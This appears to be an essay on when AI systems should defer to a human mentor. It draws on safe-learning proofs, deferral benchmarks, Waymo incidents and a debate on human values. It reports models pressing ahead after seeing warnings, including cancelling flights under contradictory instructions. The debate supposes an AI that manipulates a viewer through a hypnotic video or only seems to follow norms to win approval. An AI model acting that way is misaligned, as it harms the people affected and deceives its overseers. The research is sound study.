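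The AI can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The AI never observes how risky an action was, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. Under this assumption, if two cases are a distance d apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d. With L = 0.1 and two fires 0.2 apart, the chance falls by at most 2 percentage points.

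This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and his colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, then in the worst case an AI that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The cases can fall into so many small regions, each with its own right answer, that the AI never asks about any case in most of the regions.

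The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor at occasional random steps to improve its predictions. Before acting, it also finds the most similar case in which the mentor took the action it is about to take, and asks if that case is too different from the current one. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for standard methods to learn, then as the number of steps T grows, the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

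The improvement the theorem guarantees can be extremely slow. If each case has ten measured features, the limit on the share of steps on which the AI asks a question falls roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/42). Halving that limit would require T to grow by a factor of about four trillion. An AI might do much better than this in practice.

In the first version, the AI's actions don't affect how its later performance is judged. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change what is possible.

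### What a question is worth

Neither proof puts a price on delay, but at a fire every question takes time. In the earlier skyscraper example, withdrawing the crew scored 0 points and keeping it on unprotected steel scored −30. Suppose the AI would normally keep the crew inside, and let:

- q be the probability it gives to the steel being unprotected,
- r be the chance that the mentor would recognise the danger and order the crew out,
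- c be the cost of waiting for an answer, in points.

If the mentor never raises a false alarm, the AI should ask when

q × r × 30 > c

If waiting loses 1 point and the mentor always recognises the danger, the AI should ask when q is above about 3.3%. If the mentor recognises it only half the time, q has to be above 6.7%. So deferral can fail because the AI doesn't suspect danger, because waiting loses too many points, or because the mentor doesn't recognise the danger.

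### Cases that look familiar

An AI can only detect differences in features it represents. At the damaged skyscraper, a fire AI that judges similarity by appearance will put q near zero. Plaut and his colleagues suggest that existing programs for detecting unusual inputs could measure the distance, but such a program might also fail to flag the tower.

If an AI had listed the assumptions behind its usual orders, as suggested for the protocol, it could check them during the fire. After an explosion, nobody could confirm that the steel still had its shielding, so the AI would have a reason to ask even if the smoke looked ordinary.

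Experiments suggest that language models often miss warnings even when the relevant information is available. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change, which meant the model should do one task and refuse or ask about the other. The best model got both right in only 59.5% of pairs. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. In some tasks, the warning appeared only after the model had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model had seen the warning and carried on. The models were also no better at holding back from tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than from tasks that only asked for a report.

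Models are also often poor at recognising that they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let the models ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%.

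This skill can be trained. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which facts to ask for in one field.

A model's stated judgment about when to ask is not a reliable guide to what it will do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on everyday tasks, such as clearing out a downloads folder. Every model asked less often when it carried out a task itself than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Every model was also less likely to go ahead, by between 17 and 63 percentage points, when an action was irreversible, such as deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. Some of these comparisons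 changed other details as well, so irreversibility may not explain the whole difference.

When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to act, the models followed the rules almost perfectly. A fire service would therefore do better to tell the AI "if nobody has confirmed the state of the shielding, ask" than to rely on the AI's general sense of when to be careful.

Newer models may have improved. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested requests to do something later, such as send a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol made a promise it couldn't keep, or failed in a similar way, in 4.4% of responses, compared with 45.9% for a group of smaller open models. It usually deferred openly. However, GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies. It is also easier to recognize that you can't send a reminder than to recognize that a familiar-looking building is dangerous.

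There is less evidence about questions of value, and it is discouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models almost never expressed indecision about which patient should get a kidney, even when allowed to abstain. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three dilemmas, including whether to stop a chemical leak at once or wait for approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. If a model's decision to wait depends on the wording, the model is not responding to how hard the question is.

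### Time to ask, and the cost of waiting

When many AIs ask for help at once, people may not be able to answer them all in time. This happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But their requests came in faster than workers could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

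Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called this an "operational management failure" in a Fortune article (2025), because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. An emergency can therefore create more questions for an AI and also cut it off from the people who would answer them.

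New situations are likely to cause this problem because one event can make many cases unfamiliar at once, and a service with enough workers for an ordinary day may then have too few. Suppose ten workers can each answer two questions a minute, and the cars send 30 questions a minute. The queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 questions are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front.

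Waiting also has consequences. If the fire AI halts a crew in a protected stairwell while it calls an engineer, the crew can still advance or retreat, but the people trapped upstairs may not survive the delay. A sensible default is to choose the step that keeps the most important options open. The developer also needs to decide in advance what the AI should do if nobody answers.

### Whether the mentor knows the answer

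Like the analysis of DAgger, both proofs compare the AI only with the person it learns from, so repeating that person's mistakes doesn't count against it. Plaut and his colleagues recognise this, and write that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. Without one, they write, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose.

A mentor can be wrong even about a simple question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport safety investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, though nobody was hit.

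That worker could have seen the right answer, but the commander at the damaged skyscraper may have no cue that would reveal it. An AI that asks only about unfamiliar cases is more likely to ask when the commander lacks such a cue. Suppose a commander is right about 990 of 1,000 fires. The AI handles the 980 most familiar ones itself and asks about the other 20. If all ten of the commander's mistakes are among those 20, the commander will answer only half of the AI's questions correctly, despite being right about 99% of all the fires.

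Most tests of when AIs should ask can't show what happens when a question is worth asking but nobody can answer it. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, for example, the simulated person knew every missing fact. These tests are still useful for measuring whether a model finds a question worth asking.

A mentor doesn't need to know the answer immediately to be worth asking. People can sometimes notice that something is wrong without knowing what, like the fire officer who pulled his crew out before the floor collapsed. They can also take more time, call an engineer and choose a step they can reverse. A commander who knows nothing about bare steel can still move the crew to the stairwell and find someone who does. An AI would also help the commander more by asking "Nobody has confirmed the shielding, should the crew stay?" than by asking only "Should the crew stay?".

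Cohen and his colleagues' proof covers some of this, because its demonstrator may change over time and respond to everything that has happened. The demonstrator could be a whole fire service, including its engineers and its procedures for questioning people about unfamiliar cases. But the AI would need a hypothesis that describes how the whole service behaves. The mentor in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's work is more limited, since it follows one fixed policy.

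People usually consult others only when they feel unsure. New York's fire chiefs had engineers' assurances about the towers, so asking those engineers again might only have made the chiefs more confident. Reversible steps are more reliable because they can protect people from a mistake nobody suspects. At the cryonics facility, crews might be able to cool the vault from outside while the city decides how much risk the bodies justify. If crews must go in now or lose the bodies, a commander still has to decide without a settled standard.

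### Whether deferring requires extending human values

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that a safe AI needs an almost complete ability to extend human values to new situations, because a powerful AI will meet cases that people's present values don't settle, such as Armstrong's example of semi-sentient teddy bears. Their critics think an AI can be safe with much less of this ability if it is cautious and follows ordinary norms.

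One critic, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, proposed roughly that an AI should learn to behave in ways that don't seem dangerous to people. Armstrong objected that a very capable AI could produce ordinary results in very unusual ways. For example, it might make a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, and choose a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that viewer. Anyone checking the video would see nothing strange.

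Byrnes replied that this objection assumes an AI that is trying to get good marks from human judges. Such an AI might well learn to *seem* to follow norms, but he had in mind one that really does follow them. This answers the objection, but developers would still find it hard to tell the two apart, since both would do well in training.

Rohin Shah suggested that an AI with good motives could instead explain the options and their consequences, then ask people what they prefer. If their answer depended on the wording of the question, the AI could ask them how they would want to be asked.

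Armstrong responded that even knowing when to ask requires a grasp of human values. For a robot, "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. He also argued that a rule about getting feedback can't replace good motives, because an AI that aimed only to satisfy the rule might fill the universe with artificial people who always gave it feedback.

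The critics replied that people already manage this. Alice can help Bob, and ask him sensible questions, without knowing what he would value after years of reflection. She could even help an alien if she first learned how it thought and was very careful in the meantime. Armstrong doubted this, because Alice might only project human assumptions onto the alien and might be unable to learn how it thought.

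Both sides accept that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, as long as it starts with enough assumptions to work them out when necessary. They disagree about whether a procedure for asking people can provide those assumptions.

Armstrong needs a stronger example than the cat. People have cared about cats for a long time, so an AI can learn from ordinary cases that crushing one is serious. It can also see that making something that might suffer is a reason to stop and ask, without knowing what people would eventually conclude about the teddies. The same knowledge helps it choose reversible steps, because every action changes something permanently and the AI has to know which changes people would mind. Familiar values are enough to judge most of those changes.

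Armstrong's position is stronger when the wording of a question determines the answer. Commanders might decide differently, for example, depending on whether they hear the frozen bodies called patients or remains. The AI could ask them which word to use, but their answer might also depend on how it asked. With today's fire AI, the city could settle the wording through an open process before any fire. This safeguard would be weaker if the AI could predict the commanders' answer to every version of the question, because choosing the wording would then mean choosing their decision.
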